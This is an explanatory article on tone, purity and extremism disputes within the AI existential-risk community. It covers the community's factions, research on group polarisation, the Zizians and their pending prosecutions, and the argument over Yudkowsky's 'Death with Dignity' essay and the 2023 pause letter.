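# Disputes over tone, purity and extremism in the AI existential-risk community

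## What the AI risk community is and what divides it

The AI risk community is the loose network of people and organisations whose main concern is AI existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Its members include philosophers, machine-learning researchers, grant-makers, employees of AI companies, policy staff and protesters. They broadly agree that the danger is real but disagree about how forcefully to say so, whether to work at AI companies, and how to treat allies who compromise.

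Such quarrels are normal in political and moral movements, and many do no harm. Some turn into a purity spiral, in which members gain standing by demanding stricter commitment. The standard then keeps rising, and moderates leave, fall silent or lose their place. Finding out whether this has happened among people worried about AI requires some knowledge of who they are.

### The factions

The oldest part of the community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would remove the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The institute he co-founded,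 now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spent years on mathematical approaches to the problem and today argues for stopping AI development. LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking and cognitive bias, grew out of his blog, and its users call themselves rationalists. Some of them went on to build AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group at an earlier job.

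Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, came to AI risk by a different route. It began in Oxford philosophy circles with donations to people in extreme poverty. Its leading thinkers then gave more moral weight to people not yet born, a position called longtermism. Extinction would prevent all those future lives, so averting it became a higher priority, and by the end of the 2010s many in EA ranked AI first among the threats. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. By Justen's count, Coefficient Giving has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016.

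Safety staff inside the AI companies form a third group. They test models, study how to control them and advise on when to release them. Many came through EA or rationalist circles, and the personal ties are close. Holden Karnofsky, for example, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to a co-founder of Anthropic and has worked there since January 2025.

Campaign groups work from outside the AI companies. PauseAI organises protests calling for a pause in training more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute, an older non-profit, has relied more on open letters.

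Journalists and insiders draw the borders between these groups differently. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, separates "safetyists", who do research and call for regulation, from effective altruists, who mostly fund such work. It places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists. Justen treats Yudkowsky's circle and Open Philanthropy's as two camps with "open wounds" between them. He works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, so he is not neutral, but his version fits the history better. In 2012 Karnofsky published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute. The two camps still disagree about Anthropic, which one sees as a hypocrite and the other as the cautious company that might prevent disaster.

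Two other groups outside the community constantly argue with it. AI ethics researchers, the best known being the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want attention on harms that AI already causes, such as biased facial recognition. Accelerationists want AI built faster and regard talk of catastrophe as fantasy or as a pretext for regulation that favours large firms.

The community was tiny for most of its history, and through the 2000s its members talked on mailing lists and blogs. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who funded them within weeks. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Open Philanthropy's AI programme began in 2016, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Late in 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which caused a major EA funder to collapse, and within weeks OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 pause letter and a one-sentence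 statement on extinction risk, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed, brought the subject into ordinary news coverage. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, after a campaign that put Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren on the same side. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly from Anthropic, and several AI chief executives then called for a slowdown.

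### Four recurring questions

The AI risk community is divided over how alarming to sound, whether to work with AI companies, whether to seek mass support, and how to treat allies who disagree. People in the community had taken up most of the available positions by the time McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 specialists for the research organisation FAR AI. The interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024.

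Some of his interviewees thought Yudkowsky was too confident of disaster and feared that PauseAI would put people off if it leaned further into protest. David Krueger, a machine-learning academic, thought the community was too timid. In his view, a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the worry clearly. The dispute over alarming language is partly about whether it wins or loses listeners, which evidence could in principle settle. It is also about candour, because someone who expects catastrophe but speaks mildly for tactical reasons gives the public a false picture of their own views.

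The argument for working with the companies, as Justen reports it, is that only a company at the frontier can do safety research on the most advanced systems, adopt voluntary rules that rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments credibly when something goes wrong. The argument against is that safety-minded people have founded and staffed the firms now racing each other. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, asked McLean to imagine that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Employees also have a financial stake in their firm's success, and some have signed contracts that limit what they can say, sometimes for life. Filan described the choice as one between an inside game of influence through jobs and contacts and an outside game of public pressure. The community has mostly played the inside game, and environmentalists the outside one. Filan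 found it hard to tell which works better.

For years most members gave little thought to public opinion. They thought working through government was futile and hoped to solve the technical problem themselves. Holly Elmore, a PauseAI organiser, called this motivated reasoning by people who enjoy technical work, and she condemned the hope of saving the world through "elite shady back-room deals". Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, similarly complained that the community seeks money, positions and influence so persistently that outsiders have come to distrust its motives. He wanted it to earn legitimacy by informing people openly. Other interviewees objected to campaigners' demands. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to weak models, make the eventual jump in capability sharper, and push development into places with looser rules. Another question is how a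 movement's radical wing affects support for its moderates, an influence researchers call the radical flank effect.

The community's angriest disputes are over how to treat allies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, criticized the company Conjecture for attacking responsible scaling policies as not going far enough. Under these policies, a developer ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. Adam Gleave of FAR AI wanted more cooperation with AI ethics researchers, because both sides want independent audits and safety tests before release. Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, divides the community into radicals, including PauseAI and MIRI, and moderates, who try to win smaller changes from company staff. He writes that people who work on radical policy change often seem "disconnected from reality and sloppy with their thinking". He is a moderate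 himself and is reporting an impression, and he concedes that better habits of thought would not show that the moderates are right about AI.

### What insiders thought had gone wrong

McLean also asked his interviewees whether the community had made any big mistakes. Their answers varied widely, and he found no consensus.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract theory, too little experiment | 9 |
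| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into being | 5 |
| Pushing views that are too extreme or weird | 4 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause | 3 (1 other favoured a pause) |
| Neglecting the public and policy | 3 |

These figures are minimums. McLean did not raise every theme with every interviewee, so although nine complained about theory, the other eight did not necessarily defend it. He chose people partly for diversity of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. Hubinger partly defended MIRI, saying that there were no highly capable general models to experiment on when it did its theoretical work.

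Some of the complaints conflict. Three people blamed the community for neglecting the public and policy, while three blamed it for promoting the pause, its best-known public demand. The answers also reflect when they were given. An interviewee who called pause advocacy a mistake in 2023 was speaking well before the head of Anthropic asked for a slowdown.

Scholars outside the community have seen more unity. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the overlapping circles of effective altruism, longtermism and existential-risk research as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined how it forms through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with the example of a computer science student who joins a campus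 group, reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums that prompted the career choice. Members carry the community's ideas into industry, universities and policy bodies.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because people can share forums, funders, vocabulary and a style of argument and still reach opposite conclusions about Anthropic. Ahmed and colleagues also show how close-knit the community is. The interviewees who called it insular had noticed that much of its research appears only on LessWrong and a sister forum, and that terms like "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, put newcomers off. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* repeats the complaint, suggesting that researchers who built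 their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. A purity spiral requires people to see where others stand, as everyone can in such a close-knit community.

### How a purity spiral works

The journalist Gavin Haynes popularised the term "purity spiral" in a BBC radio documentary. Haynes (2020) writes that a purity spiral begins when a community fixes on a single value that has "no upper limit, and no single agreed interpretation". Members can always be more committed to such a value, and nobody has the authority to say how much is enough. "Taking AI risk seriously" fits this description well.

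Haynes's main case is knitting on Instagram. A knitter named Nathan Taylor started a hashtag to promote diversity, which drew over 17,000 posts. The list of offences grew over the following months. Participants denounced a blogger for comparing a trip to India with a flight to Mars, then a wool dyer who said she was taking a break from the site because of bullying, and finally Taylor himself for a poem asking people to calm down. Haynes approached more than 20 of the leading accusers, but none would speak to him, so the story comes largely from one side. It shows the order of events, but explaining the causes requires social research.

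Discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to move them further in that direction. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reviews decades of experiments on this. In the earliest, James Stoner asked management students how much risk a person should accept in various dilemmas, had them agree on an answer in groups, and then asked for their private views again. Twelve of thirteen groups moved towards more risk. In private, 39 per cent of participants had become bolder, 16 per cent had become more cautious, and the rest had not changed. Later studies found that groups that started out cautious tended to become more so.

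Sunstein gives two explanations. A group that leans one way will mostly produce arguments for that side, so its members hear a lopsided case. People also like to hold a certain position relative to their peers, such as a little bolder than average, and they adjust their views when they learn where the average is. Seeing the others' positions without discussion produces about half the effect.

Polarisation changes what people think, but a spiral also requires people to punish each other. The most useful evidence on this comes from a wine tasting. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) gave students three cups of non-alcoholic wine, two of them identical and the third spoiled with vinegar. Each student first saw the scores of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by a computer. All four rated one of the identical cups far below the other and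 even below the vinegar. A fifth simulated taster then disagreed and gave the identical cups the same score. Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 followed the group at least far enough to score the cup the group had marked down below the identical one.

Next the students graded one another's skill as tasters, half of them publicly and half anonymously. Those who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the other tasters when their grades were public, but higher when they were anonymous. Students who had resisted the group preferred the dissenter either way.

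Willer and colleagues conclude that people who conform without conviction worry about looking insincere, and attack dissenters to prove that they mean it. In a further experiment, observers did take people who enforced a norm for true believers. The wine study was small, and its subjects were undergraduates among strangers with little to lose. Still, it can separate frightened conformists from zealots, which field observation cannot do because the two behave alike in ordinary life.

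A computer model by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) applies the same idea at a larger scale. In it, a very small number of true believers can set off a cascade of conformity and enforcement across a vulnerable population without anyone changing their mind. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, who later tested the claim that enforcers look sincere, write in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that this implies enforcement will continue for as long as a group contains insecure members with a reason to seem genuine. The economist Timur Kuran told Haynes that enforcers often punish even slight dissent because, if a group tolerates small differences, critics can find each other and organise around them.

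People then leave, a stage Yudkowsky described long before the current disputes. His essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) compares a group in crisis to a cloud of trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy, so the rest cool. In a group, the doubters leave first, the average view of those who stay becomes more extreme, and someone who used to be in the middle now stands out the most. He advised waiting until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out. The essay offers an analogy and some anecdotes, not measurements, though Sunstein also notes that departures can greatly aggravate a group's drift to extremes. After the FTX collapse, freedomandutility (2022), in *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*, feared that effective altruism was losing its moderates this way, but had no figures to show it.

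With the doubters gone, the remaining members compare themselves with a stricter average, and the process can start again from there.

### Telling a spiral from an ordinary disagreement

A group's views can grow more extreme without a spiral. Glaeser and Sunstein (2009), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, point out that polarisation can result from rational updating, as people pool what they know and become justifiably more confident. They think this explanation is implausible in many settings, because people tend to give too little thought to how unrepresentative their companions are. But it cannot be dismissed for AI, because the systems under discussion have changed enormously within a few years. Four signs, each taken from a part of the spiral's mechanism, help to distinguish a spiral from rational updating. Each can have an innocent cause, so the case for a spiral depends on finding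 several together.

In a purity spiral, the standard rises over time, so conduct that once satisfied the group later brings condemnation. A group can hold a strict standard for decades without any spiral. It also matters whether anything besides the group's mood has changed. A person who accepted work at AI companies in 2021 and opposes it in 2026 may simply be responding to more dangerous models.

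Members punish people for their associations. Telling someone that their job makes catastrophe more likely is an argument about conduct, which they can answer. Shunning people who stay friends with that person, or who decline to denounce them, is a loyalty test. The wool dyer in Haynes's story had insulted nobody and had only declined to take part.

Moderates leaving or falling silent is the hardest sign to observe, because silence leaves no record and people who have left rarely appear in surveys. McLean's interviews are some evidence that this was not happening in 2023 and early 2024. His interviewees freely criticised Yudkowsky, MIRI, PauseAI and the AI companies, many of them under their own names. However, he spoke only to people still in the field, so he would have missed any who had given up on it.

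In a purity spiral, according to Redfern and Whatmore's *History tells us that ideological purity spirals rarely end well*, more extreme opinions bring greater rewards. Among Instagram knitters, reputation and income came from the same audience, so a denunciation could cost someone their living. In the AI risk community, moderation also brings large rewards. A harsh critic of Anthropic may win admirers on LessWrong, but most of the grants come from a funder with close ties to Anthropic, and the best-paid safety jobs are at the AI companies.

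## The Zizians and earlier high-pressure groups

In October 2021, more than three years before the Zizians became national news, members of the AI risk community argued in public about whether its organisations had harmed the people who worked in them. They disagreed about what had caused the harm, and people have since offered similar explanations for the Zizians.

### The inquiry of 2021

The argument began with Leverage Research, an organisation the philosopher Geoff Anders had started a decade earlier, which later settled in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its staff studied the mind largely by experimenting on themselves and one another. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of long sessions in which colleagues probed each other's beliefs and motives. She wrote that many of them thought the group might be uniquely able to save the world, and that she had symptoms of trauma after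 she left.

Leverage was not an AI safety organisation, but its social circles overlapped with those of the AI safety community. Olli Payne, who later worked at its sister organisation Paradigm, met Leverage staff at an afterparty for an effective altruism conference. Payne took a workshop in June 2018 and found the tools so useful that Payne decided to seek a job there. This experience is compatible with what Curzi described, because a technique can help a visitor to a workshop and still harm someone whose colleagues practise it on them for years.

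The writer Aella responded to Curzi's account by praising the norms of established rationalist communities, which she believed prevented what Curzi described. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed. She had also spent time around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops and supplied MIRI with recruits. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had kept quiet until then largely out of fear. She described a psychotic episode in 2017 and connected it to her surroundings, where colleagues kept their research secret from one another and believed that a few people's work might decide whether humanity survived.

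One senior MIRI figure wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, and her other former colleagues did not accuse her of lying either. Another person, who had worked for six years at CFAR and then MIRI, had seen little of what she described but thought the two places were too varied for that to count against her account. An anonymous commenter went further than Taylor and described CFAR staff who spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders as "normies". A colleague replied that several of the commenter's claims were flatly false. Someone who knew CFAR well guessed that a randomly chosen American would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR.

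The angriest exchange was about what caused Taylor's breakdown. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, wrote that she had left out the influence of Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that became MIRI, and blamed him for the breakdown. Taylor answered in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards*. It reports that LessWrong readers' votes had put her first post above 200 points before Alexander commented, but that it had fallen to 61 by the time she wrote the second, while his comment had reached 382. Yudkowsky was among those who thought the omission of Vassar serious enough to mislead readers. The anonymous commenter objected that at least four people connected with the two organisations had suffered psychotic episodes without ever listening to Vassar's ideas, though a staff member knew of no such cases.

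Readers' votes favored the explanation that blamed a single man rather than two institutions that many of them relied on. That explanation could still be right. Nobody compared the number of breakdowns with the number among young people in other demanding jobs, so readers could not tell from the thread whether the rate was unusual.

Taylor also mentioned two suicides among people around Ziz, whose circle had split from CFAR because they thought it was corrupt. In 2017, Taylor also believed CFAR was corrupt and tried to gather a splinter group. She ended up writing blog posts instead, so the grievance alone does not explain what happened around Ziz.

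### LaSota's break with MIRI and CFAR

Ziz LaSota, a programmer from Alaska, moved to the Bay Area in 2016 because she considered AI the greatest threat to the world. She attended CFAR workshops, got to know people at MIRI and wrote a blog, *Sinceriously*. She and a few friends lived for a time on boats, including an old tugboat, to escape the region's rents. LaSota is a transgender woman, as were several of the friends. She came to believe that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had betrayed their mission and discriminated against trans women.

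In November 2019 CFAR held a reunion for former workshop participants at a wooded camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. LaSota and three others, among them Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham, blocked the entrance with vehicles. They wore robes and masks and carried leaflets denouncing the two organisations. Children were staying at the same site, and many police officers responded. They arrested all four protesters, who later accused the officers of abuse. In August 2022 the Coast Guard searched San Francisco Bay for LaSota after a report that she had fallen from a boat. Authorities allege that she faked her death to evade the protest charges, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report from February 2026.

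### What the group believed

Outsiders coined the name "Zizians". LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the term and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Nobody has published a membership list or a creed, and outsiders know of the group's ideas mainly from LaSota's blog and from former friends.

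Veganism was central to the group's morality. LaSota regarded killing an animal for food as equivalent to killing a person, which in her view made most of humanity complicit in murder. She also taught, without support from neuroscience, that the brain's two hemispheres are separate people, each with its own gender and moral character, and that hardly anyone is good in both. In practice, this divided the world into very few good people and everyone else. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* reports that followers described their outlook as "vegan Sith", after the villains of the *Star Wars* films.

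LaSota's ideas about conflict had a respectable source in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In this theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in the mind of anyone predicting the agent. This matters for blackmail because being known to refuse can change how likely a person is to be threatened. Suppose that meeting a demand means a loss of *d*, and suffering the threatened harm means a loss of *c*. People known to give in face a threat with probability *p*, and those known to refuse face one with probability *q*. Refusing is the better policy when *q* × *c* is smaller than *p* × *d*.

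For example, meeting the demand might mean a loss of 10, and suffering the threatened harm a loss of 1,000. If blackmailers can tell who will refuse, the chance of being blackmailed might be one half for someone who gives in (*p*) and one in a thousand for someone who refuses (*q*). The average loss is then 5 from giving in and 1 from refusing. If blackmailers cannot tell, both probabilities are one half, and the average loss from refusing is 500.

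LaSota applied the argument to everyday life. She held that a good person should never give in to a threat and should respond by escalating, whatever the consequences. But refusal made sense in the original argument because the person making the threat would know about the policy and be deterred by it. A landlord or a police officer seldom knows a stranger's policy and would not necessarily back down if they did. Her version also treats any unwelcome demand, even for rent, as blackmail. Nobody has shown in court that this reasoning guided any of the violence.

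### The six deaths

Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, had let several members of the group live in vehicles on his land and was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. In November 2022, prosecutors say, some of them attacked him. Sarah Hopkins reports in Open Vallejo that Lind was gravely wounded before he shot two of his alleged attackers, one of whom, Borhanian, died. Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, are charged with attempting to murder Lind and murdering Borhanian. Lind fired the fatal shot, but California law sometimes allows a murder charge against people whose violence provokes a deadly response.

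On New Year's Eve someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. It was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter Michelle, who belonged to the group. ABC News reports that Rita had texted her a few hours earlier, hoping to reconcile, and got no answer. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving and a voice shouting "Mom!" Police briefly held Michelle Zajko in January 2023. They charged LaSota, who was staying at the same hotel as Zajko, with obstructing the investigation.

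Lind survived the first attack and was due to testify about it when someone stabbed him to death outside his property on 17 January 2025. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, of lying in wait to stop Lind from testifying, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). In November 2024, Snyder had applied for a marriage licence with Teresa Youngblut, a computer science student.

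Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents in Vermont stopped a car that Youngblut was driving. Agent David Maland and Youngblut's passenger, Felix Bauckholt, died in the shooting that followed. According to court records, Youngblut got out and fired without warning, and Bauckholt tried to draw a gun before agents opened fire. Youngblut's lawyers question this account in a July 2026 motion, described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026). They say that agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid, that the agents decided more than half an hour into the stop to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and that the shooting began only after that. These claims bear on whether the stop was lawful and who escalated it, but do not directly contradict the claim that Youngblut fired.

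Maryland police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. Prosecutors say Zajko bought the gun that killed Maland, and accuse her of lying to the dealer.

### Where the prosecutions stand

In reporting up to November 2026, no court had convicted anyone over the six deaths. Some of the most recent court news comes from Andy Ngo, a writer openly hostile to the group. He attributes eight deaths to it, while the Associated Press counts six. Even so, his *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* states that LaSota faces no charge over any of the killings, although prosecutors suggest in filings that she connects the cases. His *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* gives a tentative trial date in California. Two local reporters covered the latest federal hearings, Keays (2026)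 in Vermont in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* and Fenton (2026) in Maryland in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, with a possible death sentence | Pleads not guilty; in September 2026 the judge held the first hearing in over a year and set another for 23 November | Keays, ABC News |
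| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind, with a possible death sentence | Pleaded not guilty in March 2025; still awaiting trial in February 2026 | Hopkins, The Independent |
| Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian, attempted murder of Lind | Trial tentatively due in January 2027, after long disputes over competence | Ngo |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents, burglary, conspiracy; separate gun and drug charges | Pennsylvania brought the murder case in June 2026; she denies involvement | ABC News |
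| Ziz LaSota | Possessing firearms as a fugitive | Pleads not guilty; will represent herself; Maryland's separate state case stopped in August 2026 | Fenton, Ngo |
| Daniel Blank | State gun, drug and trespass charges in Maryland | On bond since February 2026; his state case has also stopped | Ngo |

In the newest case, in Pennsylvania, prosecutors allege that Zajko took her mother to her childhood playroom and "executed her", according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). The district attorney was more guarded at his news conference, saying that if Zajko had not pulled the trigger herself, she was aligned with those who did. He believes she had help. Zajko has suggested that her father killed her mother and then himself.

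### Competing explanations

Fear of AI is the explanation with the widest implications, because the rest of the community shares that fear. When people believe the whole future is at stake, ordinary moral limits can start to seem unimportant. LaSota moved to California because of AI, and she presumably cared so much about MIRI's failings because she thought the fate of the world depended on MIRI. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) groups the "splinter sect" with coercive workshops and other scandals, and argues that the public should know this history before it trusts the community's warnings. He is right that the social circles overlapped.

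But thousands of people expect an AI catastrophe and have hurt nobody, and none of the dead had anything to do with AI. They were a landlord, a married couple, a border agent and two members of the group. Prosecutors say that Lind's killer wanted to silence a witness. A group trying to stop AI would presumably have attacked laboratories or the people who run them, but the Zizians' only known confrontation with an AI risk organisation was the 2019 protest. Courthouse News called them an "anti-AI group", but the Associated Press fits the record better by putting AI at the end of a list that starts with veganism. AI risk helped to bring these people together and made their quarrel with MIRI important, but there is little sign that it determined whom anyone attacked.

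Absolutist morality explains the choice of targets somewhat better. A person who regards nearly everyone as complicit in murder has less reason to respect their laws or their lives. A rule against ever backing down could also turn an eviction or a traffic stop into a fight. Zajko showed similar contempt for the authorities in a court filing, accusing the government of murdering Bauckholt and of threatening witnesses to protect a "murderous border patrol human". But many people hold uncompromising views about animals and remain peaceful. The filing is also weak evidence, because it dates from a year after the Vermont shooting, and anyone who believed that agents had murdered a friend might write as angrily.

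Police favour the explanation that members were isolated under a dominant leader, and the group's way of life supports part of it. Members lived on boats and in trucks, and Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year when they died. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that at a Maryland hearing in January 2026, LaSota rejected any idea of protecting her from her co-defendants, and Zajko and Blank said the same. Their attachment lasted even when they were separated. Blank had been free for months when LaSota's lawyer proposed releasing her into his custody, and Ngo reports that he was also trying to help with her court filings.

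However, loyalty is not evidence that LaSota gave orders. Three friends facing the same charges have good reasons to want a joint defence, and Blank's lawyer had argued that the court should not detain him for the people he was with when police arrested him. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with ordering anything. Her ideas could have influenced people who were no longer in daily contact with her, which would make her responsibility harder to establish.

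Mental illness appears throughout the court record, but competency hearings address only whether a defendant can now understand the proceedings and help with the defence, not their state of mind at the time of the alleged crime. Leatham's and Dao's lawyers persuaded a court that their clients were not competent, and LaSota's case stalled for months over the same issue before the judge let her represent herself in November. Life in the group might also have contributed to illness. LaSota and a friend experimented with sleeping one half of the brain at a time, which in practice meant sleeping very little, and lack of sleep can bring on psychosis. Illness explains one person's actions more easily than events in three states that involved different people. Most people with psychosis are never violent, and Taylor, who became ill in the same circles, harmed nobody.

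Another explanation is the community's tolerance of odd behaviour. Rationalists prize hearing strange arguments out, and a newcomer with alarming theories could find friends and housing among them. During the 2021 discussion, one comment said that a few weeks with certain people at MIRI or CFAR might endanger someone's mental health. An outsider was astonished to read this, but nobody else seemed to find it remarkable. However, LaSota's circle became dangerous only after it had left the community, when the people who might have argued with it were no longer around. Yudkowsky's idea of evaporative cooling is that departures make the remaining group more extreme, but in this case the people who left became more extreme.

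The order of events suggests that mounting legal trouble was another cause, largely separate from the group's ideas. The protest led to criminal charges, and LaSota went into hiding. If prosecutors are right, the rent dispute led to an attack, and someone later killed a witness to it. Each step made it harder to return to an ordinary life and gave the group more reason to fear the police. Ideology may have determined how members responded to these troubles, which were serious by 2025. With one small group and no completed trial, nobody can say how much each cause contributed, but dominant leadership, isolation and a moral code that forbade compromise are together a more plausible explanation than fear of AI alone.

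### What the organisations did

Before the violence, CFAR had published an account of its mistakes in handling abuse allegations against a man in its circle. By the time of the 2019 reunion, LaSota and her friends were no longer welcome at its events. Individual members gave much of the warning about the group. One set up a website about it before the killings of 2025, and former friends described the group's ideas on forums and to reporters.

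These steps protected CFAR's own events but could do little for Lind or the Zajkos, who had no connection with the community. Workshop organisers cannot supervise the people they turn away. The police had more power and information. They had arrested LaSota in 2019 and 2023, and agents had been watching Youngblut and Bauckholt for days before the stop in Vermont.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, told a reporter in 2025 that, in hindsight, the organisation had been creating the conditions for a cult. Her admission was broader than most replies to Taylor four years earlier. People connected with CFAR also held a post-mortem on the organisation, and one participant said that almost everyone who attended had worked there. A critic who had not been invited complained online that time spent on such reflection was wasted unless it produced improvements that outsiders could see, and the participant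 thought this was fair.

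## The 2023 pause letter and the dispute over alarm

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the task of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and was not even going to try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Readers disagreed over whether he should have put it that way, and within a year a much larger audience was having a similar argument.

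### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. A project that raises the probability from 50 to 67 per cent earns one bit, and so does one that raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Yudkowsky thought the real probability was so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", and he wanted a measure that would still make the work feel worth doing.

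Most of the essay is advice on how to behave when the odds are terrible. Yudkowsky argued that people should not tell themselves a doubtful plan will work just because everyone dies otherwise. People who do this once tend to do it again at the next piece of bad news, so the assumptions add up. Three independent assumptions with a 20 per cent chance each will all hold less than 1 per cent of the time. He also argued that people should not lie to keep others calm, because nobody could then trust them if a real chance appeared. He rejected extreme and unethical acts, which he thought would not save the world in real life. An imaginary questioner in the essay remarks that some of Yudkowsky's fans do not seem safe to be around. He replied that he had failed to teach them what he knew, and would have warned them not to try if he had understood this earlier. He named nobody, and wrote this seven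 months before the first attack on Curtis Lind.

The essay's April Fool's Day date caused some confusion, and its last answer invites readers to treat it all as a joke if they prefer. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The colleague also said that not everyone at the institute was as gloomy. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

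Readers who liked the essay did so mostly for its candour. One thought humanity had roughly a 30 per cent chance of surviving but upvoted the essay anyway, because people who hide their beliefs cannot correct each other. Another had assumed the experts had a plan, learned they did not, and resolved to work on alignment. Others found the essay crushing. A computer science student at MIT, choosing a career alongside two friends, wrote that it had persuaded two of the three to stay out of AI safety. Someone replied that many people in the field thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, and that anyone who had deferred to him so completely should stop.

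The best-known reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to the name. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and the player plays in the hope of drawing one. The writer found this idea motivating, whereas "dying with dignity" brought to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. A leading alignment researcher had told the writer that they had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

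Commenters thought the card-game comparison was dangerous. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but a person who wrongly believes that only one desperate hope remains may ruin better ones that others are pursuing. The word "dignity" at least suggests caution. The writer answered that people drawn to rash plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. This is weak reassurance, since Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground. The only evidence about morale comes from people who chose to comment, and nobody counted how many researchers the essay attracted or drove away.

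### The letter and the TIME article

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI developer to stop at once, for half a year or longer, training any model stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures. It dates the letter 22 March, but the public seems to have learned of it about a week later. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio, the Montreal institute's founder and one of the most eminent AI researchers, signed on 29 March.

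In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Many people had read the letter as a demand to stop AI altogether. AI ethics researchers objected for other reasons, and *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treats their reaction as a sign of an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its future ones.

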